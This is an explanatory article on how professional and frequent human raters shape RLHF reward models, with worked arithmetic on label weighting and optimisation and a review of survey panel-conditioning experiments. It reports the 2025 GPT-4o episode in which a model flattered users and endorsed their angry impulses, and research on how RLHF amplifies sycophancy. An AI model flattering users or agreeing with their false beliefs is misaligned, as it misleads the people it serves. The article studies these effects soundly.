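# How experienced professional raters shape the preferences that reward models learn

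## How human ratings train a reward model, and who the raters are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements of the model's outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what a person would prefer and gives each output a score. They then adjust the first model until its outputs score highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT in 2022, and most chatbots are still trained partly with it. It mainly shapes tone, format and other qualities that nobody can reduce to a rule.

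The judgements come from raters, meaning anyone, paid or unpaid, whose opinion of an AI output a developer records. Professional raters regularly rate outputs for money. Some raters also take surveys very often, and some use chatbots every day. Ordinary users, who neither rate for pay nor use chatbots heavily, may like different things. If they do, a chatbot that learns from the raters will give everyone else answers suited to the raters' tastes.

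### One label, from the screen to the chatbot

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained many such models, gives two possible replies. In the blunt one, the chatbot tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep, and stop overthinking. In the warm one, it first acknowledges the stress and calls the reaction normal, then suggests practising once, choosing one or two points to get across, and resting.

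A rater sees both replies and chooses between them. In an early interface from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, raters held the conversation themselves and then marked their choice on an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. Raters usually also have written instructions to follow. In a notice about its training, Anthropic lists quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy among the criteria its reviewers apply.

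Suppose the rater mildly prefers the warm reply. Developers generally discard the strength of her preference and record only which reply she chose and which she rejected. This record is the preference label. It doesn't include her reason for the choice, and the chosen reply may only be less wrong than the other.

The reward model typically starts as a copy of the chatbot, altered to output a single number instead of text. It scores the warm reply and the blunt reply, and training adjusts its internal settings to widen the gap in favour of the warm one. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for converting the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe others copied, used 33,000 prompts at this stage. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert,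 Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that reward models in earlier work agreed with people only roughly 60 to 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

The reward model then replaces the rater. Developers give the chatbot new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty for moving too far from its original behavior keeps the chatbot from learning to write nonsense that scores highly.

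Her label about a presentation has a small influence on how the chatbot answers a person who has failed an exam or has a parent in hospital. The reward model picks up features of the writing, and the warm reply differs from the other in several: it acknowledges a feeling, gives more specific advice, and is twice as long. The label doesn't show which of these she cared about. According to Lambert, a preference for long answers is one of the biases that pass easily from labels into finished models. The standard calculation also has no term for who the rater is, so a label from someone on her ten-thousandth comparison enters it in the same form as a label from someone on her first.

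### How much human labels still matter

Developers can also have a language model compare responses in place of human raters, a practice known as AI feedback. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label in 2026 at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from a language model. For mathematics and code, developers can often do without either, because a program can check whether the answer is right or the code runs, and the result of that check supplies the reward.

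For professional work that no program can check, companies have turned to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade each response. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on the professionals who write them, traces the change to an industry worry more than a year earlier that chatbots trained on ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars having professionals write down what good work contains. People still set the standard, but they do so in advance. In many of the published recipes that Lambert describes, a language model also drafts the rubric.

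Lambert reports that academic studies find AI preference labels work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some research supports a mixture, in which people label the difficult comparisons and a model labels the rest. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Whether human labels have little bias depends on who the raters are. If most raters share a taste that ordinary users lack, that taste is a bias, and buying more labels from the same people will only reinforce it in the reward model. AI feedback does not reliably avoid this problem, because the judge is normally a chatbot that was itself trained with RLHF and may have learned the tastes of earlier raters.

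The companies' disclosures confirm that human comparisons are still used, but not what share of preference data they make up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June, describes workers from data platforms who help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a month later, lists preference data among the text and images used in reinforcement learning, but does not separate human judgments from AI ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data that vendors and "experienced professionals" created to represent office work, but does not mention preference labels.

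Human taste is most likely to matter where neither a test nor a checklist can settle which answer is better, as with the two replies to the panicking speaker. The training of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, is consistent with this. Its developers did most of the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers, then added preference reward models in the last stage to refine the model's general behaviour.

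### Where the labels come from

Developers buy many of their labels from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage contractors. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays reporting by The Information. Those sums cover all kinds of expert data, including preference labels.

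According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data lasts about six weeks, and a small one costs around $500,000. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and labels arrive in weekly batches. The buyer expects to discard more of the early labels, while everyone is still calibrating. Developers also want comparisons between outputs of the model they are currently training, so they need new labels for each new version. A contractor who stays with one client may therefore see the same family of models repeatedly.

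One contractor in 凤凰网's feature, a former journalist and content marketer who goes by the pseudonym Katya, lost her work to automation and then passed a video interview with an AI recruiter at Mercor. Her first project, writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria, stopped after two days. In her next, she rated real conversations between users and a chatbot, partly on whether the tone was right for the users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

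Academic teams more often recruit through survey platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. These are opt-in panels, which people sign up for themselves, whereas the organisers of a probability panel invite people drawn at random from the population. A person on such a platform may compare chatbot replies and fill in a psychologist's questionnaire on the same day.

Volunteers also supply ratings. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two models whose names they cannot see, then vote for one or declare a tie. Arena uses the votes mainly to rank models publicly. The voters are unpaid and have no quota, so it is hard to know how much any of them has rated.

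Finally, people label outputs while using a chatbot. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists both users and human trainers as sources of information for developing its systems, and Anthropic may train on chats that users report through its thumbs and feedback buttons. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response with no alternative beside it, so it provides different evidence from a comparison.

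User feedback can make a model too agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping such behaviour in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

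### What "experience" can mean

The word "experienced" can describe at least four kinds of rater, who may be different people. Another pair of replies in Lambert's textbook answers a question about sleeping better. One is a single plain sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark room, while the other has headings, a numbered list for tonight, daily habits and a closing note about seeing a clinician.

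Professional respondents, who take surveys very often and usually for payment, are skilled at answering questions quickly. They may satisfice, which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of the one that careful thought would give. For example, they might pick the longer reply because it looks thorough at a glance. People who have rated thousands of AI outputs have seen the headings and the closing note many times, perhaps under instructions to reward or penalise them, and may react to the pattern more than to the advice. Heavy chatbot users, who talk to chatbots daily or nearly so, also know the pattern, but they learned it by having to find the useful line in such answers without a grading guide. A sleep physician may have none of these habits and still be the only one of the four to notice a wrong claim about alcohol.

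Vendors charge high prices for professional experience, such as a physician's. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer attorneys that rate on platforms that also place doctors and engineers to teach and grade models. An expert lawyer on her first day there is still new to rating. Katya, another rater, had done about two days of paid AI training work when she started judging conversations. A study that sorts raters into "experts" and "novices" without specifying whether it means experience in a profession or in rating can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

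The GPT-4o episode shows how hard it is to tell afterwards which part of a tester's background affected their judgement. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who had absorbed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They had spent a great deal of time with chatbots, judged many outputs and learned the company's standard, and any of these could explain why they noticed what the users did not.

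### Different people, or changed people

Even when experience is well defined, a gap between experienced and inexperienced raters has two possible explanations.

Selection is a difference between groups that exists because different people join them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes better-paid AI trainers as a mixture of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and artists, full-time employees with a side job, and people with recent advanced degrees who cannot find work. An underemployed novelist may already dislike stock phrases more than the average user does when she starts rating. Selection continues after hiring. If the raters most bored by formulaic answers quit first, the veterans will look more tolerant than the newcomers even though no individual has changed.

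Panel conditioning, a term from survey research, is a change in a person's answers caused by having answered surveys before. For example, a respondent who says she owns a car may then have to answer a dozen questions about it. Next time, she may say she doesn't own one, even though she still does, because she has learned that saying yes leads to more questions. Rating AI outputs could have a similar effect, changing either how people answer or what they like. A rater who found a warm reply to a panicking speaker kind on Monday may find the same opening mechanical by Friday, after reading it two hundred times.

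Selection and conditioning call for different remedies. To counter selection, a developer can recruit a broader set of people or use post-stratification, which reweights the answers so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits such as age. Reweighting helps only if those traits track the difference in taste, and age may be a poor predictor of who dislikes stock phrases. It does nothing about conditioning if the work changes raters of every age alike. To counter conditioning, the developer has to limit how much each person rates or keep bringing in new people. New people don't reduce selection, however, if they arrive through the same recruiter for the same reasons.

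Comparing experienced raters with newcomers on a single day cannot show whether rating work changed the experienced raters' preferences or whether they differed from the start. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time or randomly assign how much prior rating each person does. Paid work adds a complication, because a professional's labels may reflect the client's instructions more than her own preferences. If the guidelines change halfway through a contract, the rater's preferences could appear to have changed.

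In 2023, Lambert and colleagues observed that the usual methods treat a rater's successive labels as independent, although her preferences may shift as she works through many examples. They asked, "How does repetitive labeling of preference data shift one's preferences?" As worded, the question presupposes some shift but leaves its size and direction open. They considered the effect of repeated labeling separately from who the raters are and whether they are diverse enough, which they listed under another heading. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook repeats the question about repetitive labeling verbatim among the open problems of preference data.

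## Theory: why a few busy raters can decide what a reward model learns

We can work out how the differences between experienced raters and other people affect a reward model without knowing why those differences exist. A rater who has always liked short answers and one who came to like them on the job produce the same preference labels, and the same formula turns those labels into scores. The formula is simple enough to work through by hand, and it gives the most influence to the raters who label the most.

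### From labels to scores

For two responses with scores r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that it doesn't change the best chatbot for those scores either.

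Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss, a number that is low when the reward model gave high probability to the choices that raters made:

loss = −(sum over all labels of log P(chosen over rejected))

A rater's choice adds about 0.1 to the loss if the reward model gave it a 90% probability, and about 2.3 if the model gave it 10%. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) sum this loss over a dataset in which each entry records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not who the rater was.

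Suppose raters compare the same two responses, A and B, n times and choose A k times. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is chosen equals k/n, which makes the score difference log(k/(n − k)). A reward model flexible enough to fit the data therefore reproduces the share of labels that A won. A rater who gave 800 of those labels counts 40 times as much toward that share as a rater who gave 20.

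Developers do correct for a similar imbalance between prompts. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the longer rankings would have dominated the loss, as Lambert explains. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore averaged the loss over the pairs within each ranking. They also accepted no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. Their loss has no similar correction for raters, so a contractor who ranked twice as many prompts had twice the weight.

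### Ten raters against ninety

Suppose 100 raters give 10,000 labels in total, each comparing a terse response with a longer one, like the two answers about sleeping better. Ten of the raters do this for a living and supply 80% of the labels, or 800 each. The other 90 supply about 22 each. The ten professionals choose the terse response 70% of the time, and the others choose it 40% of the time.

The busy raters cast 5,600 votes for the terse response and the others cast 800, so it wins 6,400 of the 10,000 labels, or 64%. The reward model therefore scores it 0.58 higher than the longer response, even though 90 of the 100 raters lean towards the longer one. If each rater counted equally, the terse response would win 43% of the vote and score 0.28 lower than the longer one.

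The ten raters need to supply only a third of the labels, not 80%, for the pooled result to cross 50%. They reach a third when each of them does four and a half times as much work as each of the others, roughly the difference between working full time and working one day a week.

Majority voting can widen the lead further. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's choice on each comparison and treat the dissent as noise. If three labels drawn at random from this pool decide each comparison, the terse response wins about 70% of the time instead of 64%.

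These figures are all invented, and real workload figures have to come from datasets that record who gave each label. A developer with such records could get the 43% by giving every rater the same total weight, which is one of several possible corrections. The reward model can't do this by itself, because its data doesn't show whether 800 labels came from one person or from 800 people.

### What optimisation does to a small lead

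A 64% preference sounds mild, and a chatbot that gave terse answers 64% of the time would at least reflect the mixture of labels. The next stage of training usually isn't so gentle. It maximises the chatbot's average score minus a penalty, which is a weight β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's response probabilities have moved from the original ones. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

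new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(score/β)

For two responses, this multiplies the original odds by e^(score difference/β). In the example, e^0.58 equals the odds in the labels, 64 to 36, or 1.78. A penalty weight of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, about 315. If the chatbot originally gave terse and longer answers equally often, it now gives terse ones about 99.7% of the time.

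| Penalty weight | Terse output, counting labels | Terse output, one vote per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 6% |

For the same 100 people, the two ways of counting produce chatbots that differ by 21 percentage points when the weight is 1 and are nearly opposite when it is 0.1.

The result also depends on the starting point. If only one answer in 100 was terse originally, the same calculation ends at 76%. The calculation describes an ideal endpoint with only two possible responses. A real chatbot can write countless others, and developers stop training before it reaches any exact solution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cautions that whether the ideal endpoint is more concentrated than people's own responses depends on the reward, the original model and the human responses.

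Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimisation makes a trait more common exactly when, among the original model's responses, those with the trait tend to have a higher value of e^(score/β). They studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any measurable trait of a response, including length.

They also tested the prediction on existing reward models. For each of several factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As predicted, choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts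 where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence for the amplifying step, although the experiment didn't vary who had supplied the labels.

### Why more labels from the same people add little

Developers who buy more labels because they suspect the existing ones are unrepresentative waste most of the money if the same people supply the new ones.

Medical statisticians know the problem from trials that randomise whole groups of patients, such as everyone at one clinic. Patients at the same clinic resemble each other, so each additional one provides less new information. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the standard correction, which Donner, Birkett and Buck proposed. For groups of equal size m, one divides the number of observations by the design effect:

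design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For preference labels, raters take the place of clinics, and m is the number of labels per rater. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of variation in labels due to lasting differences between raters. If ρ is 0, raters are interchangeable, and another label from the same rater adds as much information as one from a new rater. If ρ is 1, each rater always makes the same choice, so her labels after the first add no information.

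Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for their reward model. If the contractors had split the prompts evenly and each prompt counted as one label, each contractor would have supplied 825 labels. With a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 42.2, so the 33,000 labels carry as much information as about 780 independent ones.

Most of that information comes from each contractor's first 100 labels. Those 4,000 labels are worth about 670 independent ones, and the remaining 29,000 add about 110. Forty raters with this ρ can never provide the equivalent of more than 800 independent labels, however many they produce. With 400 raters, 33,000 labels would be worth about 6,500.

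The ρ of 0.05 is a guess. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), no one has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF raters. A ρ of 0.01 would raise the 780 to about 3,600, and a ρ of 0.2 would cut it to about 200.

Unequal workloads make things worse. Among the 100 imaginary raters, the busy ten each supply 8% of the labels, and no amount of extra labelling in those proportions would reveal more about general taste than about 16 equally busy raters could. (The figure is one divided by the sum of everyone's squared share of the labels.)

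The correction applies to estimates of what people in general prefer, where the uncertainty is about people. A label on a new prompt can still teach the reward model a lot about responses. If all 40 contractors would reject an answer with the wrong date, only one of them needs to label it. Extra labels add little mainly on questions of taste. The design effect also doesn't measure bias, only how far an estimate might stray by chance. The 64% in the example is wrong because the busy raters' tastes differ from those of the other raters.

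### What pooled comparisons recover

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one true score and that raters disagree because they make random errors in judging it. That assumption fails when raters want different things, but training still produces scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what those scores mean.

They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and the criterion she was applying. Her experience as a rater would also count. They prove that a reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses to the same prompt.

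Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a reward model at minimum loss ranks responses by their average win rate in the labels. At that minimum, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals the actual one. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so the scores must put the responses in the same order as their actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each response any score.

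Whether this vote is fair depends on who votes. Halpern and colleagues define the win rates using a rater drawn at random from the whole population, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes a rater chosen uniformly at random for each query. In practice, the next label most likely comes from whoever has been labelling most, and the Borda result then holds with each rater's vote weighted by their number of labels. In the example, ten people hold 80% of the votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", since the scores also depend on how the developer sampled the comparisons.

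Even if every rater had the same number of votes, counting them would not measure how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of customers have high incomes, and a mention makes each of them one unit worse off but each low-income student ten units better off, then mentioning the grant benefits customers by 1.2 units on average but loses 80% of the comparisons.

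Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited labels. Comparisons could fail in this way for terse answers. A busy rater saves a few seconds on each one, while a newcomer to the subject may not understand it at all, but the data record only which answer each of them chose.

Halpern and colleagues say that Borda counts also tend to favour responses that nobody much dislikes over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The critics they cite think this gives bland answers an advantage. But when the voters are busy raters who share a taste, an answer can be distinctive to the public without any of the voters disliking it.

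An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how hidden context affects reward models trained on real labels. They used a dataset published by Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of cases, and the one trained on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%. The combined model preferred it in 25.1%, so adding the helpfulness labels partly undid the effect of the harmlessness labels.

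The researchers then trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response. In one version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. The lower figure made the mixture detectable even though the model had no record of which criterion applied to which label. A difference between veteran and novice raters might be detectable in the same way, but the experiment mixed criteria and did not compare raters by experience.

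Borda counts also give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants the warm reply to win can rank its closest rival below responses she likes less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors can influence the result through the comparisons they provide as well as through their choices. Busy raters have the most influence of both kinds because they provide the most labels. However, most contractors probably have little incentive to misreport, since they are paid for labels and not for results.

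### When the work changes everyone

Giving each rater one vote would keep the 90 raters in the example from being outvoted, but it would not help if the work had shifted all 100 raters' preferences in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about what they call rater state, meaning a rater's mood, attention and self-control while working. Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from raters under strain, and the strain changes their chance of choosing a particular response by δ. The response's share of labels then changes by f × δ. Random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, but these changes all have the same sign, so they remain in the average however large the dataset grows.

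In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance that each favors a particular response by 15 percentage points. If that response would otherwise have won 50% of comparisons, it now wins 53%, which puts its score 0.12 ahead. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier example, the chatbot's output shifts from an even split to 77% against 23%.

The raters needn't influence one another for this to happen. If people who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts become more alike, the shift stays the same size but becomes harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each giving one label, would be equivalent to about 48 independent observations if the correlation within groups (ρ) were 0.1.

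They predict that raters under strain come to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay any advice. This is a hypothesis, and they have no rater data. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, which expose workers to violent and abusive material. Little of it concerns people who compare chatbot replies. Their values for f and δ are also illustrative. They say it would count against their hypothesis if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for validation rises with a rater's total exposure, requires records that only companies and vendors hold.

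The arithmetic is better supported than the psychology, and it applies whether or not raters are distressed. The same equation would apply, with the opposite sign, to a rater who has grown tired of warm openings. Averaging across raters would not remove any panel conditioning that most of them share. It would leave selection effects only to the extent that the people who take up rating differ from the public.

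Developers usually test a reward model by checking its predictions against labels they held back from training. This test would also miss a shared shift if the same workforce supplied those labels, because the labels would contain the same shift and a reward model that had learned it would score better.

### When busy raters do no harm

An uneven workload isn't harmful in itself. Statisticians have studied the same issue in trials that patients can enter more than once. *Re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings* explains that the difference in average outcomes between treatments is the same whether averaged over episodes of illness or over patients, unless the effect of treatment depends on how many episodes a patient has. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* describes a similar condition for hospitals, where results might depend on size because staff at larger hospitals have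 different experience.

The gap between the average preference across labels and the average across raters equals the covariance between raters' workloads and their preferences, divided by the average workload. In the example, the gap is 21 percentage points (43% versus 64%). It would be zero if the ten busy raters had chosen terse answers as often as everyone else.

Even then, chance would affect the result. Suppose that individual raters' liking for terse answers has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and is unrelated to workload. The result from 100 equally busy raters would typically differ from the population average by 1.5 points, and the result from the lopsided group by nearly 4, which is enough to reverse a close preference.

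A developer can't assume that a rater's workload and taste are unrelated, because selection and panel conditioning both tend to connect them. Selection would over-represent the tastes of people who are willing to keep rating, and conditioning would usually change the busiest raters most.

The influence of busy raters also matters less when they differ from others only in how strongly they prefer a response. If the other 90 raters chose terse answers 55% of the time instead of 40%, counting labels would give terse 67% and counting people would give it 56.5%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the chatbot would end up terse 99.9% of the time in the first case and 93% in the second. Under strong optimisation, disagreement about which response is better changes the chatbot's behaviour far more than disagreement about how much better it is.

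Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another case in which the reward model generally ranks responses by their average benefit. This happens when raters' departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for every response. Ordinary inconsistency may come close to meeting these conditions, but a taste for short answers doesn't, because it raises a rater's opinion of all short responses together.

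Giving busy raters extra weight may even help when a question has a right answer. If the busy ten recognised the correct response 90% of the time and the others 60%, that response would get 84% of the vote if every label counted equally, but only 63% if every rater did. But one reward model usually handles both kinds of question. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same internal settings produce all of its scores, so labels on one prompt can change the scores on another. They cite a proof that such a model can rank two responses the wrong way round even when every rater agrees about them, because it fits the kinds of difference that carry most weight in the rest of the data. If a developer relies on veterans for difficult factual comparisons, the reward model could therefore also pick up their taste in prose.

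Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of how well reward models trained on some labellers predict the choices of others. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. A separate set of labellers, who had supplied no training data, also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers.

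The 2.8-point drop is small, but it is an average over all prompts and can hide a sharp disagreement about a few. If the fifth group had held opposite preferences on 5% of the comparisons and identical ones on the rest, accuracy would have fallen by only 2.2 points. The five groups had passed the same screening test, and the separate set came from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". Their check compared paid raters with other paid raters, so it couldn't show how far either set's preferences were from those of the people who would use the chatbot.

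## Survey experiments on whether answering repeatedly changes the answers

Survey researchers faced the problem of repeated questioning long before reward models existed. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld noted that repeated interviews can affect people's opinions and behaviour, as Struminskaya and Bosnjak recount in the review chapter *Panel Conditioning*. Organisations that question the same people for years need to know whether those people still resemble the public, so several have run experiments on their own panels. The questions are about pensions, politics and food poisoning rather than chatbots, but a good experiment can distinguish people who changed from people who were different from the start.

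### How researchers deal with dropout

Researchers cannot observe how experienced respondents would have answered if they were taking part for the first time, so they need a substitute for those answers.

Comparing veteran panelists with new recruits can be misleading if some kinds of people drop out more than others. Suppose 100 people join a panel and half of them follow the news closely. Over time, 10 of the close followers and 30 of the others quit. Of the 60 who remain, 40 follow the news closely, or 67%. If 50% of new recruits do, the veterans seem to have grown more interested in the news, although nobody's habits have changed.

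Survey panels can lose more than half their members over several years. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, runs a probability panel whose members take about two surveys a month. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) reports that of the 5,338 people who joined in 2014, 2,188 were still active in 2020.

Researchers who compare veterans with recruits usually rely on post-stratification, which weights the groups to match on chosen traits. This removes the effect of dropout only if those traits capture what made people leave. Dropout is harder to account for when there are no recruits for comparison. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which covers an Austrian election survey, relates the quality of people's answers to the number of survey rounds they had completed, up to 23. People who complete 23 rounds may have been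 unusually conscientious from the start, which could hide a decline in care.

A stronger design randomly varies how often people answer surveys. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from spring 2020 that invited a random seven eighths of a German probability panel to 16 extra weekly surveys about the pandemic. The rest stayed on the usual schedule of one survey every two months. The two groups started out alike, so dropout before the experiment couldn't explain a later difference.

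Dropout during the experiment could still bias the comparison if the heavier schedule drove away a particular kind of person. In three of the ten regular surveys that followed, the 5,598 people in the weekly group were less likely to take part than the 799 others. Cornesse and colleagues therefore adjusted for traits that predicted participation. Their design measures only the effect of additional experience, because even the newest members had already received ten regular invitations.

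Researchers can also vary the order of questionnaires. In the simplest version, one random group answers questionnaire A and then B, while another answers B and then A. Each questionnaire then has answers from people who have already completed the other one and people who haven't, all recruited in the same way. But the people with more experience answer later, after some participants have dropped out and events may have changed opinions.

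*Respondent Conditioning in Online Panel Surveys* (2016) describes two field experiments in a probability panel. The analysis adjusted for dropout with propensity score weighting, which uses people's recorded traits to make the compared groups more alike. It also checked other explanations using records of how people had completed the questionnaires. There was little evidence that experience answering surveys improved the answers and none that it made them worse.

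### How answering could change an answer

A survey question can prompt a person to think about a topic. She may then discuss it with friends or read about it, and by the next survey she may have formed an opinion she would not otherwise have. Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith (2009), in *Attitudes over time*, call this the cognitive stimulus hypothesis.

A repeat respondent may also learn how questionnaires work. Someone who has used many rating scales understands the instructions and makes fewer mistakes. An experiment can separate this general skill from familiarity with a particular question by giving everyone the same number of surveys but repeating the question for only some participants.

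Respondents can learn which answers trigger extra questions, as in the earlier example of the car owner. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* (Toepoel, Das and van Soest, 2009) cites Mathiowetz and Lair's study of a health survey in which people reported fewer difficulties with daily life the second time. Mathiowetz and Lair suspected that respondents had learned that reporting a difficulty led to a series of follow-up questions. A rating interface could create the same incentive if it required a written reason for every strong preference, because raters could save effort by marking their preferences as mild.

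People may become less guarded as they come to trust whoever is asking. Two experiments that Cornesse and colleagues review found opposite effects. In one, earlier questions about drunk driving and minor theft made people more likely to report them later. In the other, earlier questions about alcohol and drugs made people less likely to report using them.

Finally, people may get tired of surveys and satisfice more.

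Some of these changes affect what a person thinks or does, while others affect only what she reports. The difference matters to survey researchers because a change in reporting can be an improvement if it makes the answer more honest. A reward model is trained on the reported choice in either case.

### Facts, knowledge and behaviour

In June 2007, Toepoel and colleagues put the same nine questions, of several types, to 981 members of a Dutch panel and 2,809 members of a new panel. Members of the first panel received questionnaires every week and had belonged for an average of six years and eight months, while members of the new panel were answering their first questionnaire. Both panels came from random samples, and the researchers weighted the answers by sex, age and education.

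| Question | Type | Trained: yes | Fresh: yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you know what campylobacter is? | Knowledge | 25.2% | 13.9% |
| Do you know what salmonella is? | Knowledge | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Do you know what cross-infection is? | Knowledge | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Have you heard of the pension-awareness foundation Pensioenkijker? | Knowledge | 39.7% | 22.0% |
| Did you think about your retirement age last year? | Behaviour | 60.5% | 59.1% |
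| Are you retired? | Fact | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| Will pensions be higher in about ten years? | Attitude | 24.1% | 26.8% |
| Will people be more satisfied with their pensions by then? | Attitude | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| Will many people retire partially in future? | Attitude | 64.0% | 62.8% |

Only the knowledge questions about campylobacter, cross-infection and Pensioenkijker showed statistically significant differences. Almost everyone already knew about salmonella, so respondents had little left to learn about it. *Can I use a Panel?* (2007), an earlier study by the same team, Das, Toepoel and van Soest, also found conditioning in knowledge questions but not in the other types.

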